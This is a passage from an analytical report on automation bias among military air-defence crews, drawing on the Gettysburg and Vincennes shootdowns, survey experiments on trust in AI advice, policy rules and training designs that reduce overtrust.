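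The cruiser and the carrier had little practice together. The Navy had planned a ten-day group sail, in which the ships of a strike group train together, but cut it to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. One strike group official complained that there was no time to try something, see it fail and try something else. The *Gettysburg* and the carrier then spent nearly 60 per cent of their underway time apart. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the cruiser operated with the group on only seven days.

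### How much of it was overtrust

The investigation attributes the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, a clear case of overtrust. The overtrust is odd because the cruiser's equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks, and people in the gauge experiment caught more failures when reliability varied.

One likely reason is that these faults are hard to see at a console. When Link 16 or IFF fails for one jet, the screen still shows its track but without the friendly label, and operators may see no sign as obvious as a drifting gauge that the equipment is at fault.

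The crew's belief about the equipment did harm when combined with its belief that all the aircraft had landed. Suppose 16 friendly jets are returning and one enemy missile is among them. Working equipment shows 2 per cent of the friendly jets as unknown, and failing equipment shows 30 per cent. The missile always shows up as unknown. The table gives the chance, as the crew would see it, that one unknown track is the missile.

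| | Crew thinks every jet has landed | Crew knows that 16 are returning |
|---|---|---|
| Crew thinks the equipment works | 100% | 76% |
| Crew knows that it is failing | 100% | 17% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Knowing about the faults would not have helped a crew that thought no friendly aircraft were in the air. Knowing only about the returning jets would have helped somewhat, but a crew needed both facts to be properly doubtful. Training could have taught the *Gettysburg*'s operators how a friendly jet looks when its link drops, but they could have learned that jets were still flying only from the plan and the radio.

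Planning failures therefore mattered at least as much as overtrust. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strikes, and its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave and return. The wing's air-defence briefing had not reached every unit, and the officer in charge of air and missile defence had not fully approved it. Some radio messages from the returning flights went unacknowledged.

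Investigators also blamed the captain, finding that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too few chances for integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up, and persist, when they think a superior is wrong, whereas the officer on the *Vincennes* who suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner did so only once.

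That list includes training as practice between ships. Simulators may have taught the crew to trust its equipment, but the summary does not say so, and there is no public evidence for it. Fatigue is also unproven as a cause. The Aviationist reports it as a factor in the carrier's February 2025 collision with a merchant ship, but not in the shootdown, where it mentions only the change of watch. The Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions, so the published causes may be incomplete.

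After the *Gettysburg* fired, an airman radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. In the *Vincennes* shootdown, at least one trained observer nearby had doubted that ship's label for the aircraft. Neither the observer's doubt nor the airman's message reached the person who could act on it in time.

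### Army and Navy practice

Weeks before the *Gettysburg* fired, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares how the US Army uses Patriot with how the US Navy uses Aegis. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out that the two air-defence systems can do much the same things, including firing without human approval, and argue that each service's rules and training have led its crews to use them differently.

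| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges a track | The computer, with the automatic engagement mode as the default in 2002 guidance | Several qualified sailors, who can identify tracks by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Rote drills | A manual that warns of faulty IFF equipment |
| Resulting tendency, in their view | Towards trusting the system | Towards trusting people |

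The shootdowns give the comparison some support. Aegis had an automatic firing mode in 1988, but the captain of the *Vincennes* turned the firing key himself, and investigators of the *Gettysburg* shootdown faulted the captain's decision. In the 2003 Patriot shootdown of an F-18, a false label or track led directly to a launch that the tactical director had not intended.

It is less reliable on the *Vincennes* itself. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis had recorded a climbing track with a Mode III reply, which is consistent with an airliner, but it could not identify aircraft types, and the crew had entered the track as an F-14. They also treat the case as an example of bias against automation, but the crew's mistake looks more like too much trust in colleagues who had misread or misheard what the machine showed.

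The evidence cited about Navy training is also ambiguous. The quoted manual dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. It warns that the IFF equipment may be faulty and advises getting as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact, but adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that advice would doubt the equipment and shoot anyway. The situation with the returning Super Hornets matched the manual's description, with a faulty IFF system and little time.

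The *Gettysburg* case also shows that people still depend on the machine when they make the decision themselves. The captain based his decision on tracks that a network and an IFF system had failed to label. A whole watch team that does not know what its displays have left out can add as little to the system's assessment as Hawley's poorly trained Patriot crews.

Two shootdowns 36 years apart cannot show which service's approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues give no error rates, and the systems face different conditions. A cruiser protects itself as well as others, and usually tracks airliners and friendly jets at the same time. A fair comparison would need error rates for both systems in equally busy airspace, with identification equipment in similar working order.

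## AI decision aids and what training does for their users

Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado as a missile because the jet's flight path fitted criteria that engineers had written into the software. Many newer military aids instead use models that learn from examples. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels on a large set of images or tracks. Nobody writes down what makes a track hostile, so instructors can tell a crew less about how the aid goes wrong.

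Commanders already use such aids to choose targets. The American Maven Smart System finds targets by combining image recognition with other data. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relays a Washington Post report that US forces used Anthropic's AI to find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

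### Errors that nobody wrote down

After the Tornado shootdown, the RAF board could identify the faulty rule, and an instructor could have taught other crews about it. Developers can measure how often a learned model errs on test data, but they often can't say which real objects will fool it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* treats the lack of accurate training data as one of the most serious problems for autonomous weapons. It cites Arthur Holland Michel, a UN disarmament researcher, who argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the data sample developers use to build and verify a system.

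A learned model, like a trainee, can come to rely too heavily on a cue that was always reliable in training. If every friendly jet in its data answered the IFF query, it may treat a missing reply as near proof that a jet is hostile. A simulator that drew its tracks from the same data would hide this weakness from the crew, because none of its friendly jets would fail to reply.

Operators could still learn a model's weak points from experience, as the railway signallers did with their route-setting software, but missile crews get much less feedback.

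### What a confidence score means

Many learned models attach a confidence score to each label, such as "hostile, 90 per cent". That score is calibrated if about 90 per cent of the tracks that receive it are hostile. A model that is well calibrated on its developers' data can be badly calibrated in the field, because its scores depend on the threat rate in the developers' data.

If half the tracks in the data were hostile, a score of 90 per cent means that the evidence favours "hostile" by 9 to 1. Where only one track in 100 is hostile, the odds are 1 to 99 before considering the evidence and 9 to 99 afterwards, which is a probability of about 8 per cent.

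| Score on the screen | Real chance if half the tracks are hostile | If 1 in 100 is hostile | If friendly tracks outnumber hostile ones by 4,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 91% | 20% |

The last column is plausible. Brookings reports that the Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the 2003 war. The board summarized this as a ratio of 4,000 to 1.

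Engineers can correct the scores if they are given the local threat rate, but the same evidence then produces different scores in the simulator and on deployment, so a crew needs to know which rate its scores are based on. The correction fails if hostile and harmless tracks look different in the field from those in the data. A model that sorts objects into a fixed set of categories can also give a high score to an object that belongs to none of them.

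### When the software changes

Developers usually improve a learned model by training it on more data, which can also change its answers on tracks unrelated to the error they meant to fix. Suppose an aid labels 1,000 friendly tracks, 100 of which come from aircraft with faulty transponders. The crew has learned that the old version often mislabels those 100, so the operators check all of them and trust the rest.

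| Friendly tracks | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled hostile, faulty transponder | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Wrongly labelled hostile, all others | 0 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Wrong labels that the crew catches | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong labels that the crew accepts | 0 | 10 |

The new version makes half as many errors, but the crew using it accepts ten more wrong labels than before. The developer's overall accuracy figure would not reveal this, and the crew would be slow to notice. If it learned the correct label for one in ten of the tracks it had stopped checking, it would see about 900 of those tracks, on average, before discovering the first of the new errors.

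These numbers are invented, but students in the ship-classification experiments adjusted slowly when the aid changed, which supports the same conclusion. So does the trouble crews had with Patriot's new software in 2006, although that software was not a learned model.

Retraining would help only if the simulator ran the new version and someone had found out where that version makes errors. Finding the errors may be harder. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials, each involved in a Pentagon project that used AI for tasks such as identifying targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although Pentagon guidance from 2021 encourages this, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials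 can't represent the more than 300 AI projects under way.

### Nine countries and ten aircraft

People also bring beliefs about AI to their first session with an aid. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how those beliefs affect the use of advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

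Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they answered, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

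People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. To see whether knowing about AI made a difference, Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI and fitted a curve to the rounds with AI advice.

| Measure of AI background | Chance of changing the answer, lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
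| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI products) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the hump as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate how much they understand. On this reading, novices are wary of AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and those with the most knowledge strike a balance.

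The evidence that switching declines at higher levels of background is weaker than it looks. The published coefficients put the peak at a combined score of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. The simple averages peak earlier, near the middle of the sample, but on the fitted curve switching was still rising with background for most respondents. The 16 per cent at the end of the combined curve seems to correspond to a score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, the coefficients give about 19 per cent, almost the same as for complete novices. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about real experts.

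Switching answers is also a poor measure of automation bias, because it counts taking good advice the same as taking bad advice. Respondents got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing between two options, and a person who knows they are guessing loses nothing by switching. One result in the appendix does separate good switches from bad. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased, which fits the theory better than the hump does.

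Other effects were small. After AI advice, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds and 1.7 points more often when the survey had described the AI as extensively tested. Together, all the factors in that analysis explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in switching, so knowing how much someone has read about AI would hardly help an instructor predict whether that person will follow its advice.

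### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough for a person to check the recommendation.

| | Cadets | Public |
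|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice accepted, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Wrong advice accepted, share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% (interval 4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (interval 15.0 to 21.3) |

The last row is the fairer measure, because people can accept wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and AI background. By either measure, the cadets accepted wrong advice about half as often, although their figure is based on only 20 mistakes.

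The gap may be wider than it appears in the table. Wrong advice could not mislead people who had already chosen the wrong answer, because it agreed with them. If both groups did as well in these rounds as they had in practice, the public gave up a correct answer about 35 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the cadets about 11 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the public rejected correct advice in 45 per cent of rounds and the cadets in 44 per cent. These figures seem to include everyone who was already right when the AI agreed with them, because the paper counts advice as followed only when the person changed their answer. The advice was right in only about half the rounds, so if the figures counted only real refusals, people would have refused about nine correct recommendations out of ten. The figures therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that whatever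 protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The paper does not explain why its tables give higher overall switching rates than its text (14 against 6.5 per cent for the cadets). Paying attention to test results is sensible, but it brought no benefit in this experiment because the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other.

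### Does the gap show an effect of training?

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education probably helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful before they arrived. The public sample came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier, before most people had used an AI chatbot. Kahn and colleagues rightly reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but people's willingness to take an AI's advice may well have changed in those three years.

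The most awkward difference is that the cadets were much better at the task, and someone who can see the right answer has little reason to give it up. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are too few to measure a person's skill well, so the adjustment probably doesn't remove the whole difference.

The results also suggest that AI education does not explain the gap between cadets and civilians. When the analysis included both group and AI background, AI background did not predict whether a person accepted wrong advice, and the gap remained. If training caused it, the useful part was probably something other than knowledge of AI, perhaps practice in making decisions under pressure. Testing the same cadets before and after a course, or giving the course to a random half of them first, would show the effect of training far better than a comparison with civilians.

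The gap is also a problem for the earlier survey. Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by saying there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently. If the West Point result holds, the nine-country percentages can't be used as estimates for soldiers.

### From a survey to a console

The survey's ten-second limit for an aircraft picture reproduces some of the time pressure on a crew, but respondents had to answer before they saw the advice. A Patriot operator usually sees the computer's label first and has to form an independent view with it already on the screen. Answering first probably makes people more resistant to bad advice, so the survey may understate how often a crew would accept it.

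Respondents also had no other tasks, whereas complacency mostly appears when other tasks compete for attention. The AI was wrong about half the time, and respondents never found out. A real aid is right far more often, and its users build up trust over hundreds of correct labels. The survey therefore measured how willing people are to follow advice from an unfamiliar AI. It did not test for omission errors.

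Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, though the 2025 sonar experiment with serving personnel arguably came earlier. Rested operators in the sonar experiment accepted 27 per cent of the aid's wrong circles, about three times the cadets' 8 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the operators did not record an answer before they saw the circle. But the sonar task was much closer to the operators' real work, so it is safer to plan around the higher figure. According to Kahn and colleagues, earlier surveys of military samples mainly measured attitudes, and found people who trusted AI in principle but were cautious about how to use and oversee it.

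### What the rules ask of operators

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012, and the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires commanders and operators to exercise an appropriate level of human judgement when they use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023).

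Instructors can't tell from the word "appropriate" how many wrong labels a crew should catch, and designers can't tell from it whether the screen should show the threat rate a score assumes. Investigators may settle the question after an accident. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. That makes it clear who is to blame for accepting a wrong label, but it doesn't help the operator recognise one.

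It is also unclear which aids the directive covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, and that the definition must change to include it. Until the definition changes, the rules for a missile's operators may not apply to the analyst whose software chose the target.

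On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, CSIS reports. The deadline was 3 September, but officials were still revising the text after UN talks on autonomous weapons early that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on The Washington Post.

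The clearest international statement on training is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to judge when to use it and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". This is hard to do for a learned model, because its developers may not know all its limitations and an update can change them.

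Under the May 2025 draft of UN rules on autonomous weapons, states were to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias as far as possible. Fakti.bg reports that at the September 2026 talks, US and Russian diplomats removed other safeguards from the draft, including a requirement that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. Removing that check affects operators more than a general warning about bias does, because training people to catch wrong labels does little if no one has to look at them. The draft was not a treaty, and countries planned to meet again in November to decide whether to open formal negotiations.

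None of these phrases sets a pass mark for a crew. A pass mark could be the share of wrong labels that the crew catches on the current software at realistic speed, but a useful test would have to be long. A crew that accepted 8 per cent of wrong labels, the cadets' rate, would still catch every error in a test with 20 wrong labels about one time in five, and a crew that accepted 14 per cent would do so about one time in 20. Each update to the model could make the result out of date, so an army that updated every few months would have to keep repeating the test.

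## Training and trainer design that reduces distorted learning

Researchers have tried several ways to keep training from teaching operators the wrong lessons, mostly with students in laboratories. Every remedy has a drawback, and most can create a new distortion if instructors overdo them.

### Practising with automation that fails

Trainees can learn that an aid is imperfect by seeing it fail during practice. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in a series of experiments with a simulated spacecraft, whose life-support system ran automatically until a part such as a valve failed. An aid then named the fault and proposed a repair. The operator could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. The operator also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it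 appeared.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008 that people who had experienced an aid's failures in training were less complacent with it afterwards. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), examined whether experiencing a failure also reduces commission errors. Their 88 engineering students practised diagnosing faults by hand for about four hours and had to pass a test. The experimenters then introduced the aid, explained that it was reliable but not perfect, and told the students always to check it. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong. Every student then saw 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

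| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

One early failure cut the share of students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis from 20 to 5 per cent. The difference is statistically significant, but one more mistake in the early-failure group would have made it non-significant. Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those with an early failure looked at 97 per cent of the readings needed to check them, and the others looked at 92 per cent. The extra checking took no measurable extra time.

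Two students still made the error, so this is strictly consistent with the claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training can't prevent automation bias. But if the estimate is right, one failure removed about three-quarters of the commission errors, and a reduction of that size would be well worth having in a missile crew.

Experience of one kind of failure seems to protect people only against that kind. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 students with a diagnostic aid. For one group, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training. The other group was told that failures might occur but saw none. In the test, the aid worked for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had practised with misses.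 At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers found the reverse. Wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't make them watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. An air-defence training scenario therefore needs to include attackers that the system misses as well as friendly aircraft that it labels hostile, and probably false tracks too.

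In the 2008 test, the students who had only heard the warning did almost as well as the others when the aid missed a second fault, because they had learned from their first miss. A missile crew given only a warning would have to learn the same lesson during a real attack.

Practice with failures may also need to change how people check. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 42 people an aid that was right 18 times and then wrong once. The experimenters had explicitly warned them to check, but 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those had opened every reading needed to see the error. Those 11 had spent less time on each reading than the people who caught the error, which suggests that they looked without taking in what they saw. An instructor who counted only clicks would wrongly conclude that they had checked properly.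 Asking operators to say what a reading implies before they accept the diagnosis might work better, though these experiments did not test that.

Instructors also have to decide how often the automation should fail. If a trainer mislabels one track in five and the real system mislabels one in 500, crews will learn an error rate that is 100 times too high. During a missile attack, they may then reject correct labels or waste time checking them. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate imperfect automation anyway. The Berlin students became more careful after only one failure, so instructors could probably keep failures rare and tell crews the real rate.

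Someone must also know what the real failures look like, which is hard with software that learns from examples. In 2006, Hawley and colleagues listed training for unreliable automation among the unresolved issues in air and missile defence.

### Telling operators how often the aid is wrong

The quickest remedy is to tell operators the aid's error rate, which takes a minute. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 people from a Canadian university who searched sonar images for mines. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers kept its overall accuracy at 83 per cent but varied the balance between false alarms and misses. In one setting it gave a false alarm on 12 per cent of the images without a mine and missed 22 per cent of the mines, and in the other the rates were 24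 and 10 per cent. The researchers told half the participants the false-alarm rate before each session with the aid.

Participants who weren't told the rate reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms. Their threshold for reporting a mine fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation, while the informed group's hardly moved. Mines were equally common in both settings, so keeping a steady threshold was more sensible. The informed group also trusted the aid more, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects.

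Neither group seems to have gained much from the aid. After some practice, participants got 84 per cent of the images right on their own and 81 or 82 per cent with the aid, which was right 83 per cent of the time. If the person and the aid had made their mistakes independently, someone who weighed both perfectly would have got about 90 per cent right. The script that the experimenters read out may be part of the problem. As printed in the paper, it pairs the higher false-alarm rate with fewer detected mines, although the aid found more mines in that setting.

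In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied the effect of disclosing an aid's reliability, using a simulated combat identification aid that queried a target's transponder much as IFF does. Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their firing threshold to it more appropriately than those who did not. The task is closer to a missile crew's than mine detection is, but again the participants were not deciding about real targets.

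How much an operator should trust a particular alert still depends on the threat rate. Half the images in the mine experiment contained a mine, so the aid's rectangles were right 87 per cent of the time in the first setting and 79 per cent in the second. If only one image in 100 had contained a mine, those figures would have been about 6 and 4 per cent. Knocton and colleagues suggest that researchers try disclosing the probability that an alert is correct instead. For an air-defence crew, someone would have to calculate that probability using the threat rate in the crew's own sector and update it as the rate changed.

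Disclosing an error rate can also mislead a crew if they aren't told where the errors occur. If nearly all the errors involve jets with faulty transponders, as in the earlier example, a crew that hears only a low average rate may reasonably stop checking altogether.

### Matching the threat rate, or adding artificial threats

Instructors can make a scenario's threat rate realistic, but this takes a lot of simulator time. At a threat rate of 1 per cent, a crew must work through about 5,000 tracks to practise 50 engagements. Crews could save time by practising the engagement steps in busy scenarios and judgement in long, quiet ones. Instructors would tell the crew which type each scenario was and, before deployment, what threat rate to expect.

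Scenarios with frequent threats can still teach recognition, since the threat rate mostly changes people's thresholds, but the hallway shooting experiment gives reason not to rely on this too much.

Airports instead raise the threat rate during live work through threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. Screeners therefore keep seeing targets and getting feedback, much as people did in Wolfe's bursts of common targets, and supervisors can track how many each screener catches. The method is worthwhile even if it causes some unnecessary bag searches, because it helps screeners catch more real weapons.

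The same method could do harm in air defence. The earlier crew, with a d' of 2 and equal payoffs, sees 1,000 tracks, 10 of them hostile. Adding 100 artificial attackers would raise the hostile share from 1 to 10 per cent and lower the formula's best threshold from 3.3 to 2.1.

| Of the 1,000 real tracks | Threshold 3.3 | Threshold 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks engaged | 1.0 of 10 | 4.6 of 10 |
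| Harmless tracks engaged | 0.5 of 990 | 18 of 990 |

The crew would stop about four more attackers and engage about 17 more harmless aircraft. That might be worthwhile against ballistic missiles but would be terrible near an airliner route. Adding simulated friendly aircraft that look suspicious, such as fast jets that don't answer the IFF query, would give crews practice at holding fire without making attackers seem more common.

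Artificial threats work at airports because a screener can't tell them from real ones until after responding. A more basic obstacle to using them on a weapon's display is that crews need to know which tracks are simulated, and the labels and interlocks described earlier exist to make sure they do. Hiding the labels would also teach crews that approving a launch usually has no consequences, since 10 of every 11 attackers in the example are artificial. Commanders could safely use unlabelled artificial tracks only on a console that can't fire a live missile, which generally means taking the crew off duty.

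### Withdrawing cues and delaying feedback

The Rescorla-Wagner rule implies that trainees who already rely on a target box will learn little about the raw evidence while the box is on the screen. An instructor can remove the box permanently or only on some tracks. The table applies the rule to a trainee for whom the box already has an associative strength of 0.9, again with a learning rate of 0.2.

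| Ten more hostile tracks | Strength of the raw evidence | Strength of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box always on | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Box on every second track | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Box always off | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Trainees should learn to read the raw evidence fastest when the box is removed, but their reliance on the box should barely change. Alternating practice with and without the box should reduce that reliance, because the box and the raw evidence together then lead trainees to expect the outcome too strongly. These predictions still need to be tested with crews.

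According to Chavaillaz and colleagues, airport screeners usually learn from images without automatic support, although the newest X-ray machines frame suspicious objects in red. European rules require at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. A four-year study of 5,717 screeners found that detection improved quickly over roughly the first 50 hours of this training and more slowly after that, so learning to read raw evidence takes a good deal of practice. Trainees also score worse at first without automatic cues, which can make a course look less effective than it is.

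Operators who can do a task by hand may still use an aid badly. Participants in the 2012 spacecraft experiment practised by hand for a whole session before any of them used the aid. Of the 14 who then worked without it, 13 diagnosed the critical fault correctly, compared with 24 of the 42 who used it. Crews therefore need to practise first without the cue and then with a cue that is sometimes wrong. When participants went back to manual work for one 40-minute block, the share of correct diagnoses did not fall, so a short period with the aid had not eroded their manual skill.

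Chavaillaz and colleagues built a middle level of support, which put the red frame around the whole bag and left the screener to find the object. A missile console could similarly alert the crew to a problem without marking the track. Operators would still have to examine the evidence, but they may not have time to during a missile attack. Vicente et al. (2025) call for continuous evaluation of AI in education and training because such systems can harm what trainees learn.

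Trainees can come to depend on immediate feedback, just as they can on a target box. If a simulator gives the answer after every track, they can use it to correct themselves without learning to judge their own decisions. Researchers who study movement skills call this the guidance hypothesis. It implies that people who get less frequent feedback may do worse during practice but better later, although experiments have given mixed results.

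For threat rates, however, the evidence favours more feedback, because without it people adjust their thresholds much less. Delaying the answer avoids some of this conflict. The crew first commits to a decision and gives its reasons, and the instructor then reveals whether the track was hostile. Instructors could give full feedback early in a course and later run whole sessions without any, followed by a debrief on every track that mattered. The no-feedback sessions would be closer to a real watch, but by a debrief hours later the crew may have forgotten its reasons. A recording of each operator's screen would help.

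### Giving credit for holding fire

The mark scheme in the section on firing thresholds awarded no points for a correct hold, and the threshold that maximised the score was 0.3. Adding 15 points for each correct hold makes B equal to 1 and moves the threshold back to 1.0. This removes the bias in the marks, but the unrealistic threat rate still has to be corrected separately.

Instructors should also look at why crews held fire. Hawley and colleagues use "positive human control" to describe firing decisions, including decisions not to shoot, that come from conscious problem solving rather than simply following the system. A crew that held fire because nobody noticed the track has not shown that kind of control. A debrief is too short to review hundreds of holds, so the instructor could pick the few harmless tracks that looked most hostile. For each one, the crew would explain what evidence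 it had and what would have changed its mind, much as the US Navy's stress-training programme taught officers to test a first assessment.

People can also practise response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action. *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (Biggs, Cain and Mitroff, 2015) found that people with poorer inhibition shot more civilians in a simulated shooting task. Some of the volunteers then did three one-hour sessions on two inhibition tasks, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Itchy Trigger Finger?*, while others practised visual search as a comparison.

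The Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training* reports that volunteers tended to shoot fewer civilians after the inhibition training, while those who had practised visual search showed no change. TheGIST's *The neuroscience of (not) pulling the trigger* (2015) adds that the inhibition-trained volunteers also hit more of the right targets. This suggests that they became better at telling targets from civilians, since greater reluctance to fire would by itself have reduced hits on both.

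Finding a change in one group but not the other is weaker evidence than comparing the two changes directly. The comparison training rules out an effect of practice or attention alone, but people who had spent three hours learning to stop may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. When Duke Today (2015) described the study, the researchers did not yet know how long the benefit lasts or which part of the training produced it. Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues point out in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* that studies of this kind had used untrained people, simulated weapons or both.

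Like the hallway experiment's results, results from trigger-pulling tasks may not carry over to a missile console. In automatic mode, holding fire takes an action, so inhibition training could even be the wrong practice. Crews would need to rehearse stopping the system, including aborting a missile in flight.

Giving crews too much credit for holding fire would make them hesitant. Instructors can limit this by scoring ballistic missiles separately from aircraft. A Patriot operator can withhold consent to an engagement when Weapon Safe is on, and fair scoring gives the operator a reason to do so when the label looks wrong.

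### Testing whether the training transfers

Training transfers if people use what they learned in the field. A high score at the end of a course doesn't show this, because trainees may have learned the trainer's patterns. A better test uses new scenarios on the current software, some weeks after the course. Operators handle several tasks at once, some failures come late in a long watch, and crews aren't told when or how the automation will fail. Someone outside the training team should write the test, so that instructors can't coach crews for it.

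The test should count wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected separately. Suppose two crews each receive 200 labels, 20 of them wrong.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Right labels rejected | 0 of 180 | 15 of 180 |
| Correct decisions overall | 90% | 90% |

Crew A accepted every label, while Crew B caught most of the errors but also rejected some correct labels. An overall score can't distinguish the two crews, but separate counts of wrong and correct labels rejected can. These counts also show whether training has improved a crew's judgement or only made it more suspicious, since a crew that is only more suspicious will reject more labels of both kinds.

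*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reports that participants followed a decision aid's ordinary advice 75 per cent of the time and its wrong advice 68 per cent of the time. If refusing wrong advice counts as a hit and refusing ordinary advice as a false alarm, these averages imply a d' of only about 0.2, so participants could hardly tell good advice from bad. Differences in trust explained only about a fifth of the variation in compliance, so a trust questionnaire would again be a poor substitute for measuring compliance.

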